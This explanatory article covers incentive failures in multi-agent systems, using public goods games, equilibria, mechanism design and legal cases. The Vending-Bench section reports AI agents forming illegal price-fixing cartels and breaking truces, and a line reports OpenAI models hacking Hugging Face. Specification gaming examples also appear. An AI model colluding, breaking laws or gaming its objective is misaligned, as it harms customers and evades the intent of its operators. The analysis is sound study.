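# Incentive failures in multi-agent systems whose participants obey every explicit rule

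## How a system can fail when everyone obeys its rules

An incentive failure occurs when a system's participants pursue their own rewards through permitted actions and the system as a whole fails as a result. The rules reward conduct whose combined effect defeats the system's purpose. No software fault, outside attack or cheating is involved. Economists have discussed versions of the problem since at least 1919, mostly in connection with taxes, public services and shared natural resources. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have taken it up more recently, as companies begin to let AI programs buy, sell and share resources with one another.

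*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for Australia's industry department, gives a small example. An organisation runs a team of AI agents, programs that use large language models to plan and act on someone's behalf. Each day the team gets a fixed pool of credits for a software service. Each agent draws on the pool whenever that helps its own task, and none has a reason to save. Together they use up the credits well before the daily reset, and every task stalls, including those of agents that drew very little.

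### The parts of a system

Reid and colleagues define a *multi-agent system* as one in which more than one agent operates and the agents can affect what each other does or knows. They have AI agents in mind, but the definition fits people and firms just as well, so "participant" here covers all three. Participants can form a system without exchanging messages, for example when two programs write to the same file or draw on the same credits.

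*Explicit rules* are written or coded statements of which actions a participant may take and what the consequences are. Examples include a marketplace's fee schedule and the line of code that rejects a late bid, but not a general hope that traders will behave decently. The *system objective* is what the designers or users want the whole system to achieve, as distinct from what the rules reward each participant for. In the credits example, the objective is for the team to finish a day's work, while each agent's reward depends only on its own task.

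A *mechanism* is a set of rules that turns participants' actions into outcomes and payments. Auctions, elections and tax codes are all mechanisms. *Public Goods* (Ledyard 1993), a survey of laboratory experiments on voluntary giving, describes how economists analyse one. They start with the environment, which consists of the people involved, what they want, what they own and what they know. They then add a criterion for ranking the possible outcomes, which amounts to the system objective, followed by the rules and a model of how people will respond to them. The outcome depends on both the rules and the responses, but the designer chooses only the rules.

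Ledyard gives two reasons why a planner cannot simply work out the best outcome and tell everyone to carry it out. The necessary information is scattered among participants, who may have reasons to withhold it, and self-interested participants may ignore even correct instructions. Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson received the 2007 economics prize for mechanism design, the theory that accounts for both obstacles. According to the Nobel Prize press release, the theory has helped economists identify workable trading arrangements, regulations and voting procedures.

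### Four participants and a common fund

Suppose four participants hold 10 tokens each. Each decides privately, at the same time as the others, how many tokens to put into a common fund, and keeps the rest. The fund's operator doubles the contributions and divides the result equally among all four, whether or not they contributed. The system objective is to maximize the group's total.

If all four participants give all 10 of their tokens, the pool of 40 doubles to 80 and is split equally, so each ends with 20. If one participant keeps all 10 while the other three give everything, the pool of 30 doubles to 60 and each of the four receives 15. The three givers end with 15, while the withholder ends with 25 because they also have the 10 tokens they kept. If nobody gives, each participant still has 10.

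It helps to follow a single token. Once in the fund it becomes two tokens, and the operator hands half a token to each of the four participants. The giver has paid one and recovered a half. The other three have gained one and a half between them, at no cost. In symbols, a participant who gives *c* tokens, when the whole group gives *C* tokens (including that *c*), ends with

10 − *c* + 2*C*/4 = 10 − *c* + *C*/2.

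Raising *c* by one also raises *C* by one, so the participant's own total falls by half a token (−1 + ½), whatever the others do. But the group's total is 40 + *C*, which grows with every token given.

| Number of others who give all 10 | Own total after giving all 10 | Own total after keeping all 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 |
| 2 | 15 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 |

Keeping everything yields 5 more tokens in every row. Game theorists call such a choice a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever anyone else chooses. A participant who cares only about tokens therefore doesn't need to guess what the others will do. Trust makes no difference either, because even someone certain of three generous partners does better by *free-riding*, or enjoying the shared benefit without contributing to it.

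Everyone here follows the rules, which allow any contribution from 0 to 10. The operator's arithmetic is correct, and the participant who withholds has not lied or tampered with anything, so there is no bug or exploit. The fund still fails because when all four participants make the choice that is best for themselves, they finish with a total of 40 tokens instead of the 80 available.

The failure depends on how the fund's multiplier compares with the number of participants. Suppose *n* participants equally share a fund that multiplies contributions by *m*. Each token given returns *m*/*n* to its giver, so the group gains from giving whenever *m* is above 1, and the giver loses whenever *m* is below *n*. Both conditions hold when four participants share a fund that doubles contributions. If the operator multiplied contributions by five instead, each token would return 1.25 to its giver, and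 the same four selfish participants would give all they had. Adding participants weakens the incentive to give. Among a hundred participants, a doubled token returns only 0.02 to its giver.

Several disciplines identified this structure independently. Economists call it the free-rider or public goods problem, political scientists call it the collective action problem, and social psychologists call it a social dilemma. The biologist Garrett Hardin's "tragedy of the commons" (1968) describes the version in which people take too much from a shared resource.

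The arithmetic shows which choice the rules reward, but not whether real people will make it. Ledyard describes an experiment with nearly the same design, in which four undergraduates get $5 each, put any part of it in an envelope, and split the doubled total. Purely self-interested students would put in nothing. Groups typically give between $8 and $12 of the possible $20, with some members giving nothing and some giving everything. For a single round among students, then, it is wrong to predict either that everyone will give nothing or that goodwill will fill the fund.

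### Equilibria that defeat the purpose

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each participant, from which nobody gains by changing alone. Nash (1950) introduced the idea in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*. Holt and Roth (2004) explain in *The Nash equilibrium* that if all players announced their strategies at once, nobody would want to reconsider. Full giving fails this test because any of the four could go from 20 tokens to 25 by withholding. Universal withholding passes because anyone who alone switched to giving everything would fall from 10 tokens to 5. It is also the only outcome that passes when the group plays once, as Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026) note for funds of this type in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*.

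An equilibrium is only guaranteed to be stable. One that defeats the system objective is a *degenerate equilibrium* (the term is unrelated to "degenerate games" in game theory). Experimenters often score an outcome by dividing the group's total payoff by the highest total it could have earned. The fund's equilibrium scores 50% on this measure.

Holt and Roth describe how American federal appellate judges compete to hire law students as clerks. A judge who made offers slightly before the others had first choice of the candidates, so other judges moved earlier still. Eventually they were making offers two years ahead, with only first-year grades to go on. Judges and students widely regarded the result as bad, but a judge who waited alone would have found the best students already hired.

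By the 1940s, hospitals hiring new doctors had fallen into the same race. They ended it with a clearinghouse that matches applicants to hospitals using ranked lists from both. Under its current algorithm, which Roth designed with Elliott Peranson, applicants do best by ranking posts honestly, however slim their chance of getting their favourite. Economists call a mechanism *incentive compatible* when each participant's best choice is to do what the designer intends. The clearinghouse is incentive compatible for applicants. The doubling fund is not, but it would be if the operator multiplied contributions by five instead of two.

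Many systems have several equilibria, some good and some degenerate. Wang and colleagues study a fund that pays out only when contributions reach a threshold. In their simplest version, two players hold 24 tokens each, and both receive a reward of 20 if together they give at least 24. If each gives 12, both finish with 32, and neither wants to give less because they would save at most 12 tokens but lose the reward of 20. If neither gives anything, both finish with 24. This is also an equilibrium, because a player acting alone would have to give 24 tokens to receive 20. The rules are the same in both cases, and the payoffs alone do not determine which equilibrium a given pair reaches. This is the problem of *equilibrium selection*.

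Whether an equilibrium is degenerate also depends on what the system is for. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separates settings where people want participants to cooperate from settings, such as markets, where they want them to compete. Sellers who all keep prices high are cooperating in a way the fund's participants could not, since each passes up a quick gain for the sake of the group, but their customers pay more. The system objective of a market is usually low prices and efficient trade, so the sellers' cooperation is a failure there.

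Systems whose participants all obey the rules can fail for reasons unrelated to incentives. Hammond and colleagues trained one AI model on the American convention of pulling right for emergency vehicles and another on an Indian convention of pulling left. In simulated traffic together, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Both had the same goal, and a shared convention would have fixed the problem. Incentive failures are harder to fix by agreement, because someone gains from the behavior that causes the damage. In an example from the same work, an AI assistant books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. The user benefits, but if many people do this, the booking system becomes little use to anyone.

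### Older observations of the same kind

Several well-known ideas describe related failures. Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. Most people know it in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Campbell's law, from the American psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more heavily decisions rest on a social indicator, the more subject it is to corruption and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. Campbell's example was teaching aimed at test scores. Economists call a reward scheme a *perverse incentive* when its results run against its designers' intentions. All three ideas apply even to a single participant facing a badly chosen reward. The common fund, by contrast,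 fails because most of the benefit of each gift goes to other people. Its measure isn't faulty, since tokens are exactly what everyone wants.

The usual example of a perverse incentive is the "cobra effect". In the story, British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and the breeders released their snakes when the payments stopped. This anecdote is probably untrue. The Friends of Snakes Society, in *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, traced it to an 1873 newspaper item that reported the breeding only as an allegation, and found no contemporary documentation of a breeding operation and no prosecution. In 1887 naturalists in Bombay told the government that such breeding was "highly improbable". Le Breton (2024), in *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze*, also finds little evidence for it. The story's popularity is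 a reason for caution, because neat accounts of clever people gaming a foolish rule tend to spread more widely than the evidence justifies.

### Three questions about drift

A common and much stronger claim is that incentive systems *drift* toward stable but harmful patterns. Drift means movement over time, by learning, imitation or selection, toward an equilibrium nobody planned. The claim combines three questions that require different evidence.

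Given the rules and an accurate account of what participants want, one can calculate whether a degenerate equilibrium exists. For the doubling fund, this takes a few lines of arithmetic. In a real market, the main difficulty is knowing what the participants want and which actions they can take.

An equilibrium is defined as a resting point, but the definition doesn't specify whether participants ever reach it. Holt and Roth report that in some laboratory games behaviour converges on the equilibrium quickly, while in others the equilibrium remains a poor predictor however long people play. Telling these cases apart requires observing behaviour over time or modelling how participants learn.

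No participant gains by being the only one to leave an equilibrium, but participants may leave it together, or someone may change the rules. The hospitals' clearinghouse is a rule change that has lasted. The judges had tried many reforms by 2004, the latest a year-long moratorium on hiring clerks. Holt and Roth predicted that the moratorium would not be enough, because each judge still had the same reason to hire before the others.

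## How these failures differ from bugs, exploits and cheating

Bugs, exploits and cheating can cause much the same visible damage as an incentive failure, such as a shared fund running out of money or customers overpaying, but they need different remedies. An operator who mistakes an incentive failure for a bug will search for a fault that isn't there, and one who mistakes it for cheating will expel participants whose replacements then do the same thing.

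### Four questions

Four questions separate most cases:

- Does the system do what its specification says?
- Does anyone obtain something that the designers built the system to withhold?
- Would the harm recur with other participants who had the same objectives?
- Does a patch or an expulsion end the harm, or only a change in payoffs?

Variations on the doubling fund, in which four participants each have 10 tokens, show how the answers differ. Suppose the rules also limit each person to one account.

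A bug might make the operator's software divide the pool by five instead of four. If everyone gives everything, the 40 tokens double to 80, but each participant receives 16 instead of 20, and the remaining 16 tokens go to nobody. The loss has nothing to do with what the participants want, and a programmer can end it by changing the five to a four.

An exploit requires a flaw and someone who uses it. Suppose the software fails to reject negative numbers, and one participant enters a contribution of −10 while the other three give 10 each. The fund then holds 20 tokens, which double to 40 and give each participant a share of 10. The three givers finish with 10. The exploiter keeps the original 10 tokens, takes 10 from the fund and receives a share of 10, for a total of 30. Nobody who stays within the rules can finish with more than 25. One line of code that rejects negative numbers prevents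 this exploit, however greedy the participants are.

Cheating can happen even when the software works correctly. Suppose one participant opens a second account under a false name, contributes nothing and collects two shares, while the other three contribute everything. The pool of 60 tokens splits five ways, into shares of 12, so the cheat ends with 34 tokens and the others with 12 each. Expelling the cheat ends the harm until someone else is willing to lie in the same way.

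A participant who keeps all 10 tokens and finishes with 25, by contrast, is following the rules. If the operator expels this person, a newcomer who also wants tokens will keep all 10 too. The operator can't patch the fund either, because a patch makes a system match its specification, and the fund already matches. The operator has to change the specification, for example by fining people who give nothing.

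| | Does the system follow its specification? | Does anyone obtain what it should withhold? | Would other participants with the same objectives cause the harm? | What ends it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | No | Not necessarily | Yes, and so would participants with different objectives | A patch |
| Exploit | Often not | Yes | Yes, if they find the flaw and will use it | A patch or redesign |
| Rule-breaking | Usually | Usually | Only if they will break the rules | Expulsion or enforcement |
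| Incentive failure | Yes | No | Yes | A change in payoffs |

The table's distinctions are less clear in real cases. Checking whether the harm would recur with different participants does little to separate an exploit from an incentive failure, because any selfish participant who knew about the negative numbers would have reason to use them. This check is more useful for separating incentive failures from harm caused by a few bad actors. Hospitals in the 1940s and federal judges decades later fell into the same hiring race, even though the people and jobs were different.

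Enforcement also makes the distinctions in the last column less clear, because a fine for false accounts works by changing payoffs too. But that fine enforces an existing rule, whereas a fine for withholding tokens would create a new one. Some laws even penalise conduct that complied with all of a market's specific rules.

### Related classifications

Several researchers have classified similar failures, but none of their categories matches incentive failure exactly. In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2019) lists five categories. In *accidental steering*, several agents together change a system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate, although each agent's influence might have been harmless or even useful alone. In *coordination failures*, agents get in each other's way despite having compatible goals. The other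 three involve an opponent and a victim. In *adversarial misalignment*, the opponent steers toward situations that the victim's model handles badly. In *input spoofing and filtering*, the opponent gives the victim false or selective evidence. In *goal co-option or direct hacking*, the opponent takes control of the victim or something the victim depends on.

Manheim's definition of a multi-agent failure covers both deliberate attacks and accidents. It concerns the outcome for an individual agent and does not require the system to fail. An agent that could have done well damages its own prospects because of what others do, either because its measure of success no longer matches its real goal or because a relationship it learned no longer holds. Read strictly, this excludes the common fund, where neither happens. It also excludes a cartel whose members all profit, unless the customers count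 as agents.

One of Manheim's examples comes much closer to an incentive failure. Some electricity markets set prices with an optimisation program whose criteria the producers know. The owner of a power plant can then schedule maintenance to move prices in its favour, which Manheim says the energy company Enron did legally. If no rule forbade this and every producer with the same opportunity did it, the result would be an incentive failure. But Enron is a poor example of legal conduct, because its traders also gave California's market operators false information. Timothy Belden, who ran its West Coast trading desk, pleaded guilty in 2002 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud.

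Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, object to dividing the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse. Both categories focus on the last step in a chain of causes, where a machine malfunctioned or a person used it badly. They add *structural risk*, which concerns the pressures that made the last step likely. For example, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, in what at first looked like a technical accident. Engineers had disabled an emergency braking system, reportedly out of concern that overly sensitive brakes would make the car compare badly with its competitors. Replacing those engineers would not have removed the competition. Incentive failures also come from pressures that remain when the people involved are replaced, but structural risk is a much broader category. It includes shifts in the military balance between countries, where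 there may be no agreed rules to obey.

Hammond and colleagues instead sort failures by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate. *Miscoordination* occurs among agents with the same goal, such as the simulated cars that pulled to opposite sides of the road. *Conflict* occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate when they should, and *collusion* is unwanted cooperation between such agents. Incentive failures fall under both conflict and collusion. So do sabotage and illegal cartels, because the classification does not depend on whether anyone broke a rule.

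Reid and colleagues do have a category of "strategic and incentive failures", within a framework organised by how much governance the agents share. Under *singular governance*, one organisation controls every agent. Under *federated governance*, several organisations put agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. In *open environments*, agents meet through public infrastructure that no central authority governs. The framework associates new failures from misaligned incentives with the federated tier, although the agents that used up their team's daily credits all belonged to one organisation. The tiers matter more for the remedy. A single owner can start rationing credits tomorrow, while a member of a federation has to persuade the others before anyone's payoffs change. Reid and colleagues leave out cases in which the person or organisation behind an agent breaks the agreed rules,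 which keeps ordinary cheating out of the analysis. (Engineers of distributed computer systems make a similar separation between machines that break down and machines whose owners profit by deviating.)

### Hacks and specification gaming

In *A Hacker's Mind* (2023), the security technologist Bruce Schneier defines a hack as something that a system allows but that its designers neither intended nor anticipated. He places hacking between following the rules and breaking them. The definition applies to tax codes and sports as well as computers, and a tax loophole is a standard example.

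Hacks and incentive failures overlap, but a hack surprises the designers, while an incentive failure can be predictable. Anyone who sets up a shared fund that doubles contributions, for example, can calculate beforehand that selfish participants won't contribute. A hack can also be the work of one person. A tax loophole that one person uses costs the treasury very little, but it produces an incentive failure once every taxpayer with an accountant uses it and the tax no longer raises what the legislature intended.

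Schneier's definition also depends on what it means for a system to "allow" something. The fund's faulty code allowed a contribution of −10, but its written rules did not. That contribution is a hack if the system is the code, and ordinary rule-breaking if the system is the written rules.

An AI program acting alone can satisfy its stated objective without solving the problem its designers had in mind. Researchers call this *specification gaming*. Manheim takes several examples from a list compiled by the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna. One program was supposed to sort a list and returned an empty one, which contains nothing out of order. Another deleted the file containing its target output. A robot that was supposed to move an object on a table moved the table instead.

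Some items on Krakovna's list are exploits, such as programs that took advantage of bugs in a physics simulator. The empty list is different, because the checking software did what its specification said. The designer sets the program's objective, so they can fix the problem by requiring the output to contain all the original items. A market operator can change only the rules traders work under, not what they want.

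### Mango Markets

In October 2022, the trader Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million in cryptocurrency from Mango Markets, a trading platform run by self-executing blockchain software. He maintained that he had used the platform as designed. If so, the episode might seem to be an incentive failure.

The law firm WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) describes how Eisenberg borrowed effectively everything on the Mango platform. Mango had its own token, MNGO, and offered perpetual futures on it, which are contracts that follow a price and never expire. Users could borrow against their positions, which were the only security for the loans. Eisenberg opened two accounts and placed opposite bets, so that one would gain if MNGO rose and the other if it fell. He then bought large amounts of MNGO on three other platforms.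 The price rose, the first account's position gained value, and he borrowed against it. When he sold the tokens, the price fell, the second account's position gained value, and he borrowed against that as well. Four days later, he described the affair on Twitter as a "highly profitable trading strategy" made up of "legal open market actions".

Prosecutors disagreed, and their indictment, published as the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Avraham Eisenberg* (2023), led to a trial for commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. The jury found Eisenberg guilty on all three counts in April 2024, according to the Justice Department's *Man Convicted For $110 Million Cryptocurrency Scheme*.

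In May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, overturned the verdict. He accepted that Eisenberg had manipulated the price of MNGO, but vacated both commodities convictions because prosecutors had not shown that the offences took place in New York. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because he found no false statement. Mango had no terms of service, users did not have to promise to repay loans, and the platform measured the value of the collateral itself.

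The government appealed, and its December 2025 brief cited the platform's user guide, which said borrowers must pay interest and keep a "health ratio" above zero until they repaid, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. Prosecutors also argued that the algorithm was ordinary computer code under human control, like the programs banks use to approve loans. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026, which leaves the May 2025 decision as the latest in the case.

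Eisenberg has a point about the specification, since the software valued his collateral at the market price, as its code required. Another trader with enough money and the same aim could have done the same, and preventing it would have required a change in the lending terms, such as a limit on loans against a thinly traded token. But lending platforms require collateral to stop borrowers from taking depositors' money without repaying it, and Eisenberg took nearly all of it. That makes Mango an exploit of a design flaw rather than a coding error. It also took only one person and did not depend on many users responding separately to the same rewards.

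Whether Eisenberg also broke a rule depends on which part of his conduct is considered. As WilmerHale explains, the court judged his conduct on Mango partly by how the platform worked, but judged his purchases on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market. The laws against manipulation applied to those purchases regardless of what Mango's code allowed.

### Price cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

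Vending-Bench is a test in which an AI agent runs a simulated vending machine business and tries to finish with as much money as possible. Andon Labs, which created it, also offers an Arena mode in which several agents run competing machines at the same location. Andon Labs says this leads to price wars, but Futurism reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices.

Later models behaved similarly. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a simulated year in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed and could email one another under pseudonyms. They began coordinating prices after learning that their machines would compete on a busy San Francisco street. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that,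 across all runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one.

The simulation allowed agents to agree on prices, although the Sherman Act makes price-fixing agreements between competitors a crime in the United States. Opus 5 noted at one point that price-fixing could violate the Act, but later moved toward similar schemes, including proposals to divide up products or set price floors. The cartels may therefore count as an incentive failure under the simulation's rules, if the market's objective is low prices, but the emails arranging them break the rules under American law. If the agents had instead kept prices high without any agreement, because each had learned that rivals would retaliate against a cut, customers could have paid just as much and the Sherman Act would generally not have applied.

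The Arena also allows a rough check on whether the harm recurs when the participants change, because different models receive the same goal. Changing the model made a considerable difference. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than earlier models did. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that when Claude Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, it was the only one to initiate price collusion. In other internal simulations at the company, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. These are small numbers from one company's tests, but they suggest that the cartels depend on a model's training as well as its incentives. Retraining or excluding a model might therefore help, much as expulsion helps with cheating.

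That remedy has a weakness. Opus 4.8 colluded less than its predecessors and also earned less on the benchmark, so a business owner who picked models purely by profit would have had a reason to prefer one that colluded more. The comparison does not establish that the better behaviour caused the lower earnings.

The broken truces also show how far these cartels were from equilibrium, since each agent could still gain by undercutting the price it had agreed to.

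*OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's models had broken into the AI repository Hugging Face. This was plain rule-breaking under any choice of rulebook.

### When the written rules run out

The common fund is easy to classify because its rules list every permitted contribution and what each one pays. Anyone can check that contributing 0 is allowed and contributing −10 is not. Mango is harder to classify because it had no terms of service, and prosecutors and the judge disagreed about how much weight to give its user guide.

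A ruling of 16 November 2026 raised the same difficulty. Prosecutors had accused two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, of fraudulently obtaining about $25 million in cryptocurrency on Ethereum, a public blockchain. According to Steptoe's *SDNY Crypto-Fraud Acquittal Highlights Limits Of Wire Fraud Statute* (2026), the losers were operators of "sandwich" bots, which profit by trading immediately before and after someone else's transaction. The brothers placed transactions to lure the bots, used a software vulnerability to see trades that were supposed to be private, and substituted different transactions that cost the operators millions. After a jury failed to reach a verdict, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted the brothers, relying on the Mango decision and finding no material misrepresentation.

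Clarke contrasted the scheme with *spoofing*, in which traders place orders they intend to cancel, creating a false appearance of supply or demand. Spoofing can amount to fraud because it takes place on regulated markets whose rules prohibit it. Clarke called Ethereum a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use", as quoted in Protos' *Code is Law*. The trial evidence described how Ethereum's software worked but not what its users had to do. Steptoe suggests that binding terms might have brought the case closer to spoofing.

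The conduct is easier to classify in engineering terms than in legal ones. It was an exploit, with or without terms of use, because the software exposed transactions it was supposed to keep private and the brothers profited from the flaw. Clarke's decision is consistent with this, since it concerned only the charges before the court and left open whether the conduct was right or broke some other law.

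Some supporters of blockchain systems hold that "code is law", meaning that whatever the software permits is legitimate. This principle can't help distinguish incentive failures from bugs or exploits. If the code is the only specification, the software can never depart from it (a bug), and nobody can ever obtain something the software should have withheld (an exploit). To identify either, one needs a statement of what the system should do that is separate from the code, even if it is only a page in a user guide.

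More complete rules make cases easier to label but don't necessarily make the system work better. If the fund's operator announced that everyone must give all 10 tokens, withholding would become cheating. But each participant would still gain 5 tokens by withholding, unless the operator could identify and penalize those who did.

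## Why the rational rule-follower is the threat model

Anyone designing rules for the common fund has to decide what sort of participant to expect. Generous people would fill the fund under almost any rules, while people willing to lose tokens just to wreck it would be hard to stop. The designer records this decision in a *threat model*, a description of whom the system must withstand, what they can do and what they want. For incentive failures, the usual choice is a *rational participant*, a person, firm or program that picks whichever available action best serves its own objective. To isolate the effect of the rules, the designer also assumes that this participant never breaks them.

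### From Hume's knave to Holmes's bad man

The assumption is older than computing. In *Of the Independency of Parliament*, David Hume discussed a maxim of political writers that whoever designs a constitution should suppose every man a "knave" who cares only about private interest, and should arrange matters so that this interest serves the public. Otherwise, these writers held, citizens' liberties would depend on their rulers' goodwill, which they considered no security at all. The National Constitution Center dates the essay to 1741 and identifies it as the source of Alexander Hamilton's remark that "every man must be supposed a knave".

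Hume did not believe that everyone is a knave. He found it strange that a maxim could be "true in politics" and yet "false in fact", and offered two explanations. First, people behave worse in groups, because a politician who serves the party can count on its approval and soon stops caring what opponents think. Second, assemblies decide by majority, so 51 self-interested members in a senate of 100 control every vote, however principled the other 49 are. The damage therefore depends on both how many people are selfish and how the rules combine everyone's actions. In the doubling fund, two generous participants out of four still add 20 tokens to the group's total, but in a fund that pays out only if everyone contributes, one selfish participant can prevent the payout for everyone.

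Hume's main example was the House of Commons, which controlled the government's money and could have used that control to take over the rest of the constitution. He argued that it held back because a takeover would have gone against the interests of most individual members, who hoped for the many offices the Crown could give out. The arrangement still needed some virtue, since the Crown also relied on the "honest and disinterested part of the house".

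The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes used a similar character for a different purpose in *The Path of the Law* (1897). He advised readers who want to know what the law is to look at it as a "bad man" would, someone who cares only about material consequences. Such a person wants to know what the courts will do. He sees no difference between a fine and a tax of the same amount, and to him a duty to keep a contract is a prediction that he must pay damages if he breaks it. Holmes denied that this was cynicism. He regarded the law as a deposit of society's moral life, and set morality aside only to see the law's limits clearly.

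For a designer, the exercise reduces a rule to an action and its consequence. A rule with no penalty gives the bad man no reason to obey it.

The rational rule-follower is a weaker opponent than a knave or a bad man because it would not open a false account even if the expected penalty were small enough to tempt them. When a system fails even against the rule-follower, stricter enforcement of its existing rules cannot fix the failure.

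### Rational participants in computer science

A distributed system is a set of computers that cooperate over a network, often under different owners. Engineers traditionally planned for machines that break down by chance and machines controlled by an attacker. *Rationally Motivated Failure in Distributed Systems* (Shneidman, 2008) added a third problem, the *rationally motivated failure*, in which a participant departs from the system's algorithm to get a better result for itself.

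One of Shneidman's examples involves the Transmission Control Protocol, which carries much of the internet's traffic. The receiving computer acknowledges the data that reaches it, and the sender uses these acknowledgements to decide how fast to send. A receiver that acknowledges data before the sender has sent it gets a faster download and leaves other users worse off. Researchers demonstrated this trick and others like it by changing between 11 and 45 lines of code for each, and an early experiment saturated their university's network with a single download.

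Another example is SETI@home, which used volunteers' computers to search data for signs of extraterrestrial life. A leaderboard ranked volunteers by the work they submitted. Some altered the software to upload junk labelled as finished work, damaging the experiment to earn points that had no value beyond the leaderboard.

These cases are closer to exploits or cheating than to incentive failures, because the participants departed from the prescribed algorithm. They are still useful here because Shneidman's remedy also applies to participants who obey the rules. Conventional fault tolerance recovers from failures after they occur, but rational behaviour is predictable if the designer models participants' aims correctly. The designer can then prevent the failure by changing the system to remove its conflict with those aims. Shneidman's standard is *faithfulness*, a proof that rational participants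 will choose to follow the specified algorithm. It extends incentive compatibility from what participants report to the calculations they perform and the messages they pass on.

Amitanand Aiyer, Lorenzo Alvisi and colleagues had already combined the different kinds of participant in their BAR model of 2005. The letters stand for Byzantine, altruistic and rational, which Ford and Böhme (2019), in *Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems*, define as follows:

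- *Byzantine* participants may do anything at all, including things that cost them money. The name comes from a classic problem about generals who must agree on a plan although some may be traitors.
- *Altruistic* participants follow the protocol as specified.
- *Rational* participants depart from it only when doing so improves their expected reward.

Rational participants are easier to design for than Byzantine ones. Classic agreement protocols work only if fewer than a third of participants are Byzantine. If self-interested participants deviate only for profit, a designer can hope to tolerate half of them, or even all, by making deviation unprofitable.

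The rational participant also differs from the attacker in conventional security research. Azouvi and Hicks (2019) explain in *SoK* that a security adversary wants to break a particular protection, and that the analyst usually assigns no value to success but does limit the adversary's computing power. In game theory, by contrast, agents put a value on every outcome and typically face no limits on computation. The *covert adversary* falls between the two and cheats only when nobody will notice, whereas a rule-follower has no violation to hide.

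### Two formal tests

Jamroga, Melissen and Schnoor (2014), in *On Defendability of Security Properties*, give a precise test of whether a system withstands rational participants. Let Σ be the set of all combinations of strategies that the participants could choose. The participants and Σ together form a *game frame*, Γ. A list of utilities, *u*, gives each participant's payoff for each combination. The objective, γ, is the set of combinations in which the system does what it is for. Finally, a *solution concept*, SC, picks out the combinations that count as rational, such as the Nash equilibria. The protocol is correct for those utilities if

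SC(Γ, *u*) ⊆ γ,

which means that every rational combination meets the objective. If the solution concept picks out no combination at all, then every combination in Σ must meet the objective.

Suppose each of the fund's four participants can give either all 10 tokens or none. Of the 2⁴ = 16 combinations, only full giving produces the maximum total of 80, so γ contains only that combination. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to keep everything, which lies outside γ, so the fund fails the test. If the operator instead multiplies contributions by five, the only equilibrium is full giving and the fund passes. This changes *u* but not Γ, because the participants and their choices stay the same.

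A system fails the test if even one equilibrium misses the objective. Wang and colleagues' threshold fund fails the test if each player can give either 12 tokens or nothing, because both giving nothing is an equilibrium, as is both giving 12. The fund would pass under a more optimistic solution concept, which discards any equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another. However, Jamroga and colleagues doubt that participants acting individually would necessarily reach the outcome that is best for all of them. Both players prefer success to every other outcome but could still both give nothing, so wanting the objective isn't always enough to secure it.

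A designer also has to guess what participants want. Jamroga and colleagues prove that, under common solution concepts, no protocol is correct for all possible utilities unless every outcome is acceptable. With Nash equilibrium, for example, if every participant values an unacceptable outcome above all others, nobody would gain by changing strategy, so that outcome is an equilibrium.

One way around this problem is to ask whose support the objective needs. Suppose Alice and Bob are signing a contract electronically, and the result is fair if both get a signed copy or neither does. Alice sends her signature first. If they can't rely on a third party to settle disputes, only Bob can then guarantee fairness on his own, by sending his signature back.

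In *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives*, Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias (2024) treat blockchain operators as rational participants and test whether they would misbehave. An *infraction predicate* is a yes-or-no check for a particular kind of misbehaviour, such as signing two conflicting blocks of transactions. The analysis begins with everyone following the protocol honestly. One participant at a time may then switch to its best available strategy, provided it gains more than a small amount, ε, by switching. A protocol is *ε-compliant* if no sequence of such switches ever leads anyone to commit an infraction, even though participants may depart from the honest strategy in other ways.

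In the doubling fund, suppose the honest strategy is to give all 10 tokens and the infraction is to open a second account under a false name. Suppose also that the operator catches every false account and confiscates everything its owner has. Participants who start by giving all their tokens can still switch, one at a time, to keeping them. Each gains 5 tokens at the moment of switching, so if ε is below 5, all four switch and the group's total falls from 80 to 40. If ε is 5 or more, the gain is too small to make anyone switch, and the fund stays full.

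Nobody opened a false account, so the fund is ε-compliant but not correct, which formally makes it an incentive failure. If false accounts went unpunished, the first participant to switch would open one and finish with 34 tokens instead of 25, and the fund would be neither ε-compliant nor correct.

| Version of the fund | Does every equilibrium meet the objective? | Do participants avoid false accounts? |
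|---|---|---|
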